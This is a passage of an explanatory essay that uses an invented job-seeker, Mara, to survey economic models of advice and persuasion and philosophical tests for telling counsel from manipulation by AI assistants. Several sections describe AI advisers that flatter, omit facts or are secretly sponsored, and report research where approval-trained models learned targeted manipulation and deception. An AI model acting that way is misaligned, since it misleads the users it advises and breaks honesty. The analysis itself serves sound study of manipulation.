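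With *N* messages, Mara's expected loss is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3, or about 0.016 when *N* is 3. If she ignored the agent and paid £1,500, her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083. If she let him choose the rent, it would be *b*², or 0.0025. Her typical error, the square root of the expected loss converted to pounds, is £126 if she listens and then decides, £289 if she ignores him, and £50 if he decides.

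When Mara makes the decision herself, she allows for the agent's bias, so she doesn't overpay on average, but she gets less detailed information. This hurts the agent too, since his expected loss is hers plus *b*², and he would gain if he could make her believe exact figures. Both of them determine the outcome, because he selects one of three rents and those rents depend on her knowing about his commission.

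At most three messages can get through, and there may be fewer. There is always an equilibrium in which Mara ignores the agent and he, knowing this, has no reason to say anything informative.

### When handing over the decision beats keeping it

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that a principal does better to let a better-informed agent decide than to ask his advice, unless the conflict of interest is large compared with her uncertainty. In the rent example, this follows from the formula for Mara's loss. If the agent can convey anything, *N* is at least 2, and the term *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3 is at least *b*². Her total loss from letting him choose is only *b*², so she does better to let him decide.

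He can convey something only if *b* is below 1/4. Above that, Mara has to choose between ignoring him and handing over the decision, and handing it over is still better until *b*² reaches 1/12, which happens when *b* is about 0.289. She should ignore an agent whose commission inclines him to add more than £289. (This assumes that there are flats above £2,000 for him to choose.)

| Agent's bias | Credible messages | Typical error if Mara listens, then decides | Typical error if the agent decides |
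|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | 3 | £126 | £50 |
| £150 | 2 | £208 | £150 |
| £270 | 1 (no information) | £289 | £270 |
| £350 | 1 (no information) | £289 | £350 |

Delegation has its clearest advantage over talk when the bias is small. Halving a small bias cuts the expected loss from delegation to a quarter but only roughly halves the expected loss from talk.

Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One likely reason is that an agent who expects a veto adjusts his proposals to get past it, which reveals less of what he knows. This casts doubt on the idea that a person stays safely in charge by reviewing an adviser's proposal before approving it. But a principal can use this finding only if he knows roughly how large the conflict is.

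The case for delegation also depends on the kind of decision and on how the adviser acquired his knowledge. In Deimen and Szalay (2017), the expert chooses what to learn. If he has the right to decide, he finds out what is best for himself. If he can only advise, the decision-maker will discount advice based on self-serving research, so in some situations the expert learns things equally useful to both of them. In those situations, the decision-maker does better by asking for advice than by delegating.

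*Accept or Reject* finds that in yes-or-no decisions, if the principal has no information of her own, informative advice leads to the same outcome as delegation. The adviser recommends some projects that are bad for the principal, but also enough good ones to make accepting worthwhile for her. In another paper, Deimen and Szalay describe a firm in which one division honestly reports its conclusions, but not the observations behind them, and a second division believes those conclusions without question. The informed division then gets its way regardless of which division has formal authority. Mara's question about the job had a yes-or-no answer, and the assistant gave her conclusions without the observations behind them. If her case is like these two models, her formal authority over the decision made no difference to the outcome.

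### Steering a person who makes no mistakes

The letting agent chose his words after working out the right rent, but an app's operator can set a rule in advance for which jobs its assistant will recommend. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask how much such a rule can influence someone who knows it and reasons perfectly. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate and must report the full result to a judge, and the same numbers can be used for Mara's case.

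Suppose 30 percent of jobs like the one she is offered suit her, and she thinks taking an unsuitable job is just as bad as missing a suitable one, so without advice she declines. The operator earns a fee each time she accepts. If the assistant recommended only suitable jobs, she would accept 30 percent of all offers. If it recommended every job, its recommendations would carry no information and she would decline them all.

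The operator does best with a rule in between, under which the assistant recommends, out of every 100 jobs, the 30 that suit her and 30 of the 70 that don't. A recommended job then has an even chance of suiting her, so accepting it is as good for her as declining it. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she accepts in such a tie, and the operator could make sure of it by recommending slightly fewer unsuitable jobs. She is right about 30 of the 60 jobs she accepts and all 40 she declines, which makes her right 70 percent of the time, the same as if she had declined everything.

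Mara has no false beliefs about the rule, and may even know that the operator designed it to maximise its fees. The rule has still raised the share of these jobs she accepts from zero to 60 percent, and she has gained nothing, whereas under an honest rule she would have made the right choice every time.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the only limit on how such a rule can change a rational person's beliefs is that her beliefs after the message must average out to what she believed before, as they do here (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). They also prove that the operator loses nothing by replacing a detailed report with a bare recommendation that she always follows.

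Mara's record alone would show perfect obedience, as the actuator argument implies. But the operator had to design the rule around her standards. If the assistant recommended 4 in 7 of the unsuitable jobs, only 30 of the 70 recommended jobs would suit her, and she would ignore its recommendations. If she thought taking a wrong job was three times as bad as missing a right one, she would accept only if at least three in four recommended jobs suited her. The assistant could then recommend only 1 in 7 of the unsuitable jobs, and she would accept 40 jobs in 100 instead of 60. Mara's goals limit how far the operator can steer her, although she still gains nothing from the advice.

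Sixty percent is also the maximum. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other model of communication between the same two parties. If people with Mara's odds and standards accepted 75 percent of such jobs, information alone could not explain it. They would have to be wrong about the rule, reason badly, or be influenced by something other than information.

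All this requires the operator to stick to its rule when it finds an unsuitable job that it wants her to take. An operator that cared only about fees and could decide case by case would recommend everything, and she would stop listening. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines what happens when the commitment is only partly credible, using the example of a central bank that sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes whatever the country's leader wants. Suppose the operator sometimes overrides its rule and has the assistant recommend a job whether or not it is suitable. If Mara knows how often this happens, the operator can make up for it by recommending fewer unsuitable jobs the rest of the time. She will still accept 60 percent of the jobs, as long as the operator overrides the rule in no more than 3 in 7 cases.

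An AI assistant fits the commitment assumption fairly well, because the same model and standing instructions can apply to thousands of users until someone changes them. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention the similar case of a rating agency that chooses a procedure for scoring hospitals. But a rating agency can publish its procedure, while Mara usually can't see her assistant's instructions.

### The value of free information

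The operator's rule leaves Mara no better off, but it doesn't make her worse off either, and a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 explains why. A person who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses. She expects to do better if the evidence might lead her to an option that she would then strictly prefer to her original choice. If *s* stands for a possible piece of evidence, *a* for an option and *u* for its utility, then

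Σ P(*s*) · max E[*u*(*a*) | *s*] ≥ max E[*u*(*a*)],

where each maximum is over the options and the sum is over the possible pieces of evidence. The left side is the value of choosing after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the value of choosing without it. The inequality holds because, whatever the evidence turns out to be, she can still pick the option she would have picked anyway.

In Mara's case both sides equal 0.7. When the assistant recommends a job, she is indifferent between accepting and declining, and when it doesn't, she declines, as she would have without the assistant. The operator has reduced the value of the information to zero but can't reduce it further while she understands the rule.

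The theorem concerns what she expects, given her beliefs about how the evidence is produced. Suppose she believes the assistant recommends 3 in 7 of the unsuitable jobs, but the operator has raised this to 6 in 7 without telling her. The assistant now recommends 90 jobs in 100, and she accepts them all. She is right about 30 of those and about the 10 she declines, or 40 percent of the time. Without the app, she would have been right 70 percent of the time. With enough offers, she might notice that the assistant recommends nine jobs in ten instead of the six she would expect, but few people get that many offers.

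### Conditions for rational deference

Good's theorem gives Mara a reason to look at advice, but not to replace her own opinions with the adviser's. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose a condition for replacing them, which they call "Value". It requires that a person would prefer to make any decision using the expert's opinions instead of her own. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney.

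A simpler and more familiar principle, called Reflection, requires people to adopt an expert's probabilities once they learn them. In symbols, if π stands for a person's probabilities and *P* for the expert's, then π(· | *P* = ρ) = ρ. Dorst and colleagues object that this makes it impossible to defer to a modest expert, one who isn't certain that her own opinions are the ones worth deferring to. If she is only 70 percent sure that they are, anyone who takes for granted that she is the expert is completely sure of it, and so already disagrees with her on that point.

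Under New Reflection, the usual repair, people adopt the opinions that the expert would have if she learned that she was the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too permissive. In their example, the "expert" gives a probability of only 20 percent to whichever of two possibilities is true. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely can satisfy New Reflection towards this expert while knowing that anyone who bet on the expert's opinions would lose. Value rules this expert out. Dorst and colleagues prove that Value is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own, on any reasonable measure of accuracy.

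People can be willing to let someone else decide for them without agreeing with everything that person thinks. *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Alice, who is overconfident when she says she is 75 percent sure. Someone with less information than Alice may still do better by letting her decide, whatever the stakes.

Mara might be in this position with an assistant that estimates the chance that each of 100 jobs will suit her. It gives 60 jobs a 10 percent chance, 20 a 75 percent chance and 20 a 95 percent chance. Of these, 6, 14 and 19 respectively suit her, so its estimate for the middle group is slightly too high. Mara knows only that 39 of the 100 suit her, and she wants to accept only jobs with at least a 72 percent chance, so on her own she would decline them all. If the assistant applies her standard, it accepts 40 jobs, of which 33 suit her, a clear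 improvement. She would do at least as well this way as on her own, whatever standard she set.

But if she sees the estimates and knows about the overconfidence, she can do even better by turning down the middle group, where only 70 percent of the jobs suit her. This supports Lange's view that a person should treat an AI system's output as one reason among others, provided she knows something about its errors.

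Dorst and colleagues' condition applies to an expert's opinions, but a recommendation combines estimates with a standard, which may be somebody else's. In the example, the assistant applied Mara's standard to its own estimates. An app whose operator earns a fee for each acceptance may have excellent estimates of which jobs suit Mara. She would be wise to defer to those estimates, but under the 3-in-7 rule she gains nothing by following the app's recommendations. Asking for the estimates would help her only if the operator hadn't slanted them too.

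Dorst and colleagues, like Lange, allow for deference on only some questions. For example, people defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas.

### When the person does not know the adviser's bias

Kamenica (2019), reviewing work on this kind of persuasion, describes decision-makers who understand how information is generated and react to it rationally. Few users of AI assistants have that understanding. They may not know that an operator earns a fee, let alone how often its assistant recommends something unsuitable.

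Mara can even do better by not knowing that the letting agent is biased. If she wrongly thinks he has no bias, he adds £50 and she pays it. Her typical error is then £50, the same as if she had let him decide, and well below the £126 error she makes when she discounts his advice. But if she trusts an agent with a £350 bias in the same way, she does worse than if she had ignored him. Dessein's result therefore helps her choose whether to hand over the decision only if she already knows roughly how biased the agent is. The model also assumes that she discounts advice exactly as much as she should, and experiments have tested how people really treat it.

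Mara can get useful advice without knowing the size of the bias if she asks the assistant which of two offers suits her better, rather than whether to accept one. This works only if the operator earns the same fee on both. Wolitzky gives an example, from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two products who wants a sale but doesn't care which one the buyer takes. The buyer has no reason to believe him if he praises both, but if he says only which is better for her, he has no motive to lie. This raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves both buyer and seller better off.

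She could also consult a second adviser. Wolitzky describes a case in which two advisers both know the truth and the decision-maker has an option they both dislike. If she takes that option whenever they disagree, neither can gain by being the only one to lie. She might tell two letting agents that she will stay with a friend and rent nothing if their figures differ. This would be less useful with two chatbots, which may make the same mistakes or earn fees from the same company.

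All these models hold a person's goals fixed, so the adviser can change what Mara believes about a job but not what she wants from one. They are therefore of little help, like Chin and colleagues' definition of control, if an assistant talks her into a goal.

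## Proposed tests for telling counsel from manipulation

Suppose Mara had no view on whether her career should come before her father, and the assistant's arguments convinced her that it should. A friend who is glad she is moving may call this good counsel, while her sister may call it manipulation. Counsel is influence on a person's beliefs or aims that she has good reason to accept, and manipulation is illegitimate influence that works without force. These definitions don't settle the disagreement, because the friend and the sister also disagree about which reasons are good and which influence is legitimate.

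Philosophers have therefore looked for a feature that an observer could identify before deciding whether the influence was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts from examples. Irving has failed to convince Tonya with reasons, so he exaggerates the advantages of what he wants, makes her feel guilty, nags her, or makes her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his. People ordinarily call all of these manipulation, so a good definition should cover them without covering ordinary advice.

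### Bypassing reason

One proposal is that a manipulator bypasses a person's reasoning, while an honest adviser appeals to it. The clearest supporting case is a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without thinking about it, although such advertisements almost certainly don't work as well as people imagine. Everyday manipulation rarely bypasses reasoning in this way. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty, she still deliberates, and guilt is one of the things she weighs. The job-search app's slanted rule is another counterexample, since it worked only because Mara reasoned correctly about what a recommendation meant.

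A looser version of the definition counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, which is too broad. A smoker may learn nothing new from graphic pictures of the harm smoking does. A candidate who wears a suit to an interview gives the employer almost no evidence of what he is like on an ordinary workday. Few people would call either manipulation. We could count some feelings as rational, such as fear of a real danger, but we would then have to decide which appeals to feeling are fair, which is close to the question the definition was meant to answer.

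According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Massimo Renzo thinks that manipulators exploit a person's reasoning by intentionally interfering with her efforts to respond to her reasons. An assistant that dwells on the salary so that Mara won't think about weekend shifts would fit this description. It is hard to say, though, which reasons count. An assistant that plays down her father's needs might be helping Mara respond to her reasons if these are only the ones that serve her own interests, but it interferes with her efforts if they include what she owes him.

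### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Framing supports this definition. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90 percent of patients survive it than when told that 10 percent die. A surgeon who exploits this gives accurate information, but the patient doesn't notice how the wording affects their choice.

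An assistant has to put something first in its answer, but its operator could still be at fault for choosing the order that gets the most acceptances. A developer might argue that framing is innocent because it is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this argument with the example of Jones, who can't help bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway car but isn't entitled to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes.

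The usual counterexamples to the requirement that manipulation be covert are guilt trips, peer pressure and nagging, which are obvious to their targets. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* calls the requirement too strict for this reason. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone makes his intention plain. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a useful but fallible sign of manipulation.

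Hiddenness is an even less reliable sign of manipulation with AI systems. Mara can't see how the assistant arrived at anything it told her, including the correct figure for the rents. If every influence whose workings she can't inspect were manipulation, nothing a language model told her would count as counsel. The definition is more useful if it applies only to hidden facts that would change how she treats the answer, such as a fee the operator earns.

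### Faulty mental states

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for such states. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if the person focuses too much on something that matters less to the choice. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago is a clear example of a manipulator because he gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and irrational feelings. Noggle's definition also covers an adviser who says only true things but keeps Mara focused on those that matter less to her choice.

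Pressure is the main source of counterexamples. A father who buys his son a phone to stop the nagging may have no false belief and no inappropriate emotion, since he is right that buying it will stop the nagging. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise, and they count this as manipulation although nobody has tricked him. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, which covers the examples but doesn't explain what trickery and pressure have in common. Noggle's more recent answer is that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgment, which is also a mistake. That is doubtful in the father's case, because he may judge that ending the nagging is worth the price of a phone.

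Philosophers also disagree about how to judge whether a mental state is faulty. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) describes Noggle's account as one that judges this from the point of view of the person exerting the influence. On this view, a friend who passes on a false rumour about Mara's new employer, sincerely believing it, is mistaken but not manipulative. Others judge the mental state by an objective standard. The choice matters for chatbots because a model can cause a false belief without anyone, perhaps even the model, intending it.

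### Indifference to reasons

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk grants that the trickery account handles many standard cases, but he rejects it. In later work he argues that manipulators are negligent because they choose a method of influence without caring whether it shows the person any reason to do, think or feel what the manipulator wants.

Suppose the operator of Mara's assistant tries two closing sentences on thousands of users and keeps the one after which more people accept job offers. Nobody has lied or wants the users to believe anything false, but nobody has asked whether the chosen sentence gives them a reason to accept. On Klenk's account this is manipulation, and it resembles how developers train a chatbot on approval.

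The interview suit is a problem for Klenk's definition too, because the candidate probably hasn't considered whether his suit reveals a reason to hire him and would wear it either way. The definition also seems to miss some sincere manipulators. Suppose Mara's sister phones every night to say "after all he did for you". If she has thought about it and believes that Mara's guilt reveals a real obligation, she isn't indifferent to Mara's reasons, but by the tenth call most people would say she is manipulating Mara.

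### No single definition

Perhaps no definition of manipulation can cover every example. Felicia Ackerman lists features commonly associated with it, such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, and argues that none is necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen (2025) agrees that there is no strict definition, but thinks a metaphor unites the cases. In his view, to see an influence as manipulation is to see the manipulator as operating the person like a mechanism. This is close to the worry that Mara is an actuator. Cohen also thinks manipulation isn't typically bad, because he counts acts like putting a nervous guest at ease as manipulation.

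Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, people should identify the feature that made them suspicious and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. This is good advice for Mara, who can object to an undisclosed fee without first deciding whether it counts as manipulation.

### What intent could mean for a trained model

Most of these definitions assume that the manipulator has a mind. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2023) ask how such definitions could apply to AI systems, which might manipulate people even if their designers don't want them to. They find that notions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

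A system has an incentive to influence someone if changing their behaviour would improve its score on its objective. A recommender system, which selects videos or posts, may have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to please. But a system with such an incentive may never have learned to act on it.

Harm is an unreliable sign of manipulation because small harms can accumulate unnoticed. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of someone who stays on a platform when she doesn't want to. In one evening she may lose only the chance to do the laundry, but over time she can lose years. Manipulation can also leave a person better off. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision.

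Intent is the hardest of the four to apply. *Manipulation and the AI Act* suggests that it could be the designer's intent. This covers an operator who instructs the AI to push a sponsor's vacancies, but it leaves out behaviour that nobody asked for. The paper also mentions an alternative test, foreseeable harm, as in negligence law. A developer who trains a model on people's approval, knowing that they enjoy flattery, could then be responsible for a flattering model without having wanted one.

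The system itself could also have intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which tries to clarify what the Act means by "purposefully" manipulative techniques, adopts a definition of intent that doesn't require consciousness. Under this definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This distinguishes a system that flatters to raise its score from one that flatters because flattery was common in its training text.

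To tell counsel from manipulation, researchers can look for a plan in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, though this reasoning calls for the same caution as any explanation a model gives. They could instead change the reward. If a model stops flattering a user as soon as flattery no longer earns approval, it is reasonable to say that it flattered to win approval. If it continues, the flattery may be only a habit. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) describes training a model to earn a thumbs-up from its users. Manipulation and deception aimed at particular users emerged even though the model had already had safety training.

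### Why there may be no sharp line

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes argues that there is probably no precise definition of manipulation. He works on how to give safe motives to a future AI with human-like general abilities. He wants such an AI to talk to people without manipulating their desires, so he needs a definition that a very capable system couldn't get around.

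His argument starts from the premise that human goals are unsettled and easy to change. People don't fully know what they want in the long run, and they work it out partly by talking to others. If Mara had a settled ranking of her career and her father, an adviser could help her follow it or lead her away from it. But if the conversation helps to create the ranking, there is no earlier one to compare the result with.

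Byrnes then asks why the distinction between counsel and manipulation still seems so clear. In his example, Bob lies about what a button does and someone else presses it. We trace the act past the person who pressed the button to Bob, who wanted it pressed, and we treat Bob's will as the end of the explanation. Byrnes thinks this rests on a mistaken intuition about free will, in which a person's desires have no causes of their own. Hormones, upbringing and circumstances shape everyone's desires. If we know those causes in enough detail, we can trace any act back beyond the person who did it, whether or not anyone manipulated them.

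Byrnes thinks an AI will have less use for the everyday concept of manipulation as it gets better at predicting people. A programmer who writes code for a screen menu doesn't ask whether he is respecting the menu's choices, and a very capable AI might see people in a similar way. Byrnes also points out that people choose between "counsel" and "manipulation" partly by whether they like the result. People who become good at influencing others usually describe what they do as inspiration or leadership. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulating anyone might likewise keep changing people's goals and consider this helpful counsel.

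Some commenters on the LessWrong post thought Byrnes made too much of free will. One described deception without mentioning free will. An adviser tells someone falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give her false beliefs, and she acts on them in a way that serves the adviser's preferences instead of her own. This description is clear enough to identify many cases of manipulation, but it doesn't cover an adviser who changes her preferences without misleading her. Byrnes replied that he had discussed free will mainly to open readers to the possibility that no definition exists, and that his main argument is that the definitions people have proposed fail.

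Another commenter argued that a definition must exist. A general intelligence solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones. If the part working on one small problem could freely overwrite the goals of the other parts, the whole would achieve very little. So any capable mind must have a way to stop its parts from manipulating each other. The commenter admitted that this doesn't show how it does so. Byrnes answered that the parts of a human mind aren't that separate, since people remember their larger purpose while they work on a detail.

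### The proposals Byrnes considers

In *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), Max Harms suggested a stopgap that compares a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalises the AI for any difference. Harms acknowledged that this would discourage even a harmless talk about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can also change what a person wants, and Harms replied that he meant only ultimate values. The AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling intense stories about pigs' suffering. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated his objection. The stopgap would still rule out some of the best advice Mara could get. A friend who asked her to picture her father alone after a fall might change how much she cares about living near him,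 and she might be grateful for it.

A second proposal compares the adviser's influence with what Mara would conclude on her own, given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. The influence is counsel if it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulation if it moves her away. Byrnes calls this worth considering, but doubts that such reflection has a definite result, or one that people would be happy with. He also has no idea how to train an AI to care about something so abstract.

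People who have been successfully brainwashed are glad of it afterwards, so asking for their approval later can't distinguish counsel from manipulation. One commenter described an idea from the Alignment Research Center that avoids this problem. The AI considers the opinions of all the future selves a person could become, depending on which action the AI takes. For example, an advertisement might make anyone who sees it want the world filled with paperclips. Nearly all of the person's possible future selves would not have seen the advertisement and would hate its results, so the AI wouldn't show it. The commenter admitted that the method has many complications, including how to combine the opinions of all those selves.

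Byrnes finds more to like in an adviser that has no aim for what people end up wanting. It gives Mara relevant information and lets her goals change or stay as they are. This standard matches the ordinary idea of manipulation well, but he rejects it for a practical reason. He wants future AI systems to explain surprising truths to people, and he doesn't think an adviser can do that without caring whether they understand. A good teacher notices where a student is confused and works out how to fix it. This means trying to change the student's beliefs, which in turn affect the student's desires.

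One reader suggested that the AI could try to help people fully understand the evidence and arguments, without trying to get them to accept the conclusion. This seems to describe well what decent teachers do, and it would suit Mara. Another commenter pointed out that a conspiracy theorist can also be sincere, patient and keen for others to understand, so having the right aim doesn't guarantee good advice.

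A third commenter proposed looking at whether the outcome depends on the person. If an AI steers everyone toward liking pink ponies, it will adapt its arguments to each listener, but we can predict where every conversation will end without knowing anything about the listener. To predict where counsel will lead, we would need to know what the listener is like. An outsider could check this by sending an assistant the same job offer from a hundred invented users with different lives and seeing whether it advises all of them to accept. Identical advice wouldn't prove manipulation, though, because some good advice, such as reading the contract, applies to nearly everyone.

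Finally, an AI could avoid large effects on the world, because changing a person's goals tends to have unusually large consequences. Byrnes replies that good counsel changes goals too. If a conversation leads Mara to stay near her father for ten years, it has a large effect on her life whether or not the adviser was honest.

### Fixed goals and human judgment

Several commenters thought the problem was more manageable than Byrnes does. One suggested separating preferences from plans. If Mara's preferences stay fixed, the adviser should describe what would happen under each plan. It is giving counsel if the description is accurate, and manipulating her if it distorts the description to make her choose what it prefers. An adviser that wants to change her preferences should ask permission first, even if the change would be good for her. The commenter would probably agree to be changed to enjoy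 salads more than burgers, but would want to be asked.

This works well for the rents but badly for "your career ought to come first at your stage of life", which ranks her preferences. It would also be hard to ask permission for every remark that might affect what she cares about. But an assistant could at least tell her when it moves from describing the options to recommending a priority.

Others accept that there is no exact line and would let people decide what counts as manipulation. A user could instruct an AI not to do anything she would consider manipulative, and to tell her about borderline cases so that she can decide. Critics replied that an AI with its own aims could look for methods that she wouldn't object to at the time but would have condemned if she had been told about them beforehand. It might also steer her away from questions that would expose it. Byrnes adds that an AI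 could gradually change the standards people use to judge.

One commenter proposed that people judge in advance whether a process that would change their minds is legitimate. Many people avoid heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in their preferences as legitimate. They may see a year of study as legitimate, even though it will also change them in ways they can't predict. Byrnes thought "legitimate" described what people care about better than "not manipulated" did, but it wasn't the exact definition he was looking for.

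Byrnes's argument is most persuasive about the problem he is working on. If a very capable system searches for ways round a definition, it can exploit every unclear case. Mara only has to decide how far to rely on one answer, and many cases are clearly counsel or clearly manipulation, even if the line between them is blurred. Byrnes declines to say whether his argument applies to language models. His point about unsettled goals does apply to Mara, though, because she had not settled whether her career should come first.

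### What makes trust warranted

An adviser can avoid manipulation and still not be worth trusting. A well-meaning friend with bad information manipulates nobody, but Mara shouldn't rely on him. Her trust should also depend on the adviser's competence, its openness to being shown wrong, and her own understanding of what it can do.

Marchal and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on a minimum standard of competence for each field before a system is widely used in it. Where answers are open to dispute, they would test whether the system can distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, which current models often confuse. It should also be able to explain why experts disagree, and to recognise a firm consensus even when a vocal fringe rejects it. Its knowledge has to stay consistent as the world changes. If it has information about a new pope, for example,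 it should revise what it says about the Church's views where they depend on him. An assistant that met these standards might still tell Mara to put her career first, but it would present this as an opinion.

Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to be open to being shown wrong. A system should explain its evidence on request, including which tools it used and how it chose its sources. It should also disclose how much weight it gave to conflicting evidence and, much as Lumbroso proposes for single choices, state what would overturn its conclusion. When AI systems know more than people in some field, nobody may be able to check the answers directly. Evaluators would then have to judge instead whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent.

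The user's understanding matters because the same answer can be safe for one person and misleading for another. Carroll and colleagues note that influence is less covert when the user understands the system. Knowing how a language model works internally would help Mara much less than knowing that this one is reliable on rents, that nobody has tested it on family obligations, that it tends to agree with whoever is asking, and who pays for it. This knowledge protects her only if she can act on it. If every job-search app earns the same undisclosed fee, she may understand the problem and still have nowhere better to ask.

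### Five versions of Mara's adviser

The tests are easier to compare on particular cases. Suppose the new job includes weekend shifts and Mara's message leans slightly towards accepting the job. Five assistants could reply as follows.

- The neutral adviser gives the rents, the firm's prospects and the weekend shifts, asks Mara to picture her father alone after a fall, and makes no recommendation.
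- The selectively truthful adviser says only true things, but leaves out the weekend shifts because its operator has told it to omit anything that might put users off an offer. Nobody pays for this, and the operator simply thinks people should move more often.
- The flattering adviser notices which way she leans, praises her ambition so warmly that she comes to value it more, and tells her she is right to go. Nobody asked for this behaviour, which training on approval produced. If she had leaned towards staying, it would have praised her devotion.
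- The openly partisan adviser announces that its operator wants people to put their careers first and that it will argue only for that side. It then gives true arguments that its operator considers sound.
- The secretly sponsored adviser gives all the facts, including the weekend shifts, and then recommends accepting. It presents this as an honest assessment, but it would have recommended the job whatever the facts were, because the employer pays for each acceptance.

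The table shows whether each adviser counts as manipulative under each test. The last row shows whether Mara's trust would be warranted.

| Test | Neutral | Selectively truthful | Flattering | Openly partisan | Secretly sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses her reason entirely | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Tries to induce faulty mental states | No | Yes | Only by an objective standard | No | Yes |
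| Indifferent to whether she has good reasons | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Incentive, intent and covertness | No | Yes | Depends on the meaning of intent | No | Yes |
| Changes her values, compared with an AI that does nothing | Possibly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moves her away from her idealised conclusion | No | If that is to stay | If that is to stay | If that is to stay | If that is to stay |
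| Aims at what she ends up wanting or choosing | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has a large impact | If it tips her decision | If it tips her decision | If it tips her decision | If it tips her decision | If it tips her decision |
| Distorts the facts about her plans, or changes her goals without consent | No | Yes | Yes | Only if she hasn't agreed | No |
| Mara would object if she knew everything | No | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
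| Trust is warranted | Yes, if it is competent | No | No | In its arguments, not its balance | In its facts, not its recommendation |

The secretly sponsored adviser passes two of the tests, though most people would condemn it first, because it leaves Mara's goals alone and describes the job accurately. It misrepresents only the source of its recommendation. Supporters of the fixed-goals test could repair the test by also requiring advisers to be accurate about themselves. The comparison with an AI that does nothing is harder to repair because it concerns only whether her values change. The test of idealised reflection has a different weakness, which is that if Mara would have chosen the job after unlimited thought, it classes every adviser that pushed her towards the job as giving counsel, including the one paid to do so.

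The openly partisan adviser passes most of the philosophers' tests but does badly on those based on changes in Mara's values or on the adviser's aims. The results may differ because the people who proposed the tests had different worries. Mara can discount one adviser that admits its bias, or consult another that argues the opposite. But someone worried about a single AI system that talks to a large part of the population might object even to open persuasion, because it could shift what many people want.

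The tests disagree most about flattery. The praise is visible, nobody planned it, and the adviser doesn't care which option Mara chooses. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting someone to do what she was not initially inclined to do. The flattery doesn't fit that description, because Mara was already inclined to go. Klenk's test identifies the problem best, because the adviser would have praised either choice regardless of her reasons. For chatbots that learn from approval, this seems a good reason to prefer his test, even if it unfairly counts dressing up for an interview as manipulation.

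Mara can't apply most of these tests herself, but she can send her message again in a new conversation, keeping the facts the same but leaning slightly towards staying. If the advice changes with her tone, it is probably flattery. She can also change the facts, such as by doubling the rents and saying that her father fell last week. If the assistant still tells her to accept, its advice probably depends little on her circumstances. She would still have to read the contract to find out about the weekend shifts.

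## Experiments on whether people override wrong AI advice

Experimenters give people bad advice on purpose, because a record of good advice can't show whether people checked it. They can also compare people who received advice with similar people who didn't.

### Weight on advice

Psychologists were studying how people take advice from one another long before chatbots existed. In their judge-adviser design, a "judge" makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how researchers now measure reliance on AI in a similar way. One measure is the weight on advice, which is how far the judge moves towards the adviser's estimate as a fraction of the whole distance:

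weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

Suppose Mara guesses that a flat in the new city costs £1,200 a month, the assistant estimates £1,500, and she settles on £1,300. She has moved £100 of the £300 between the two figures, so her weight on advice is 1/3. If she stays at £1,200, the weight is 0 and she has ignored the adviser. If she adopts £1,500, the weight is 1 and she has acted as the adviser's actuator, at least if she would have adopted any other figure just as readily.

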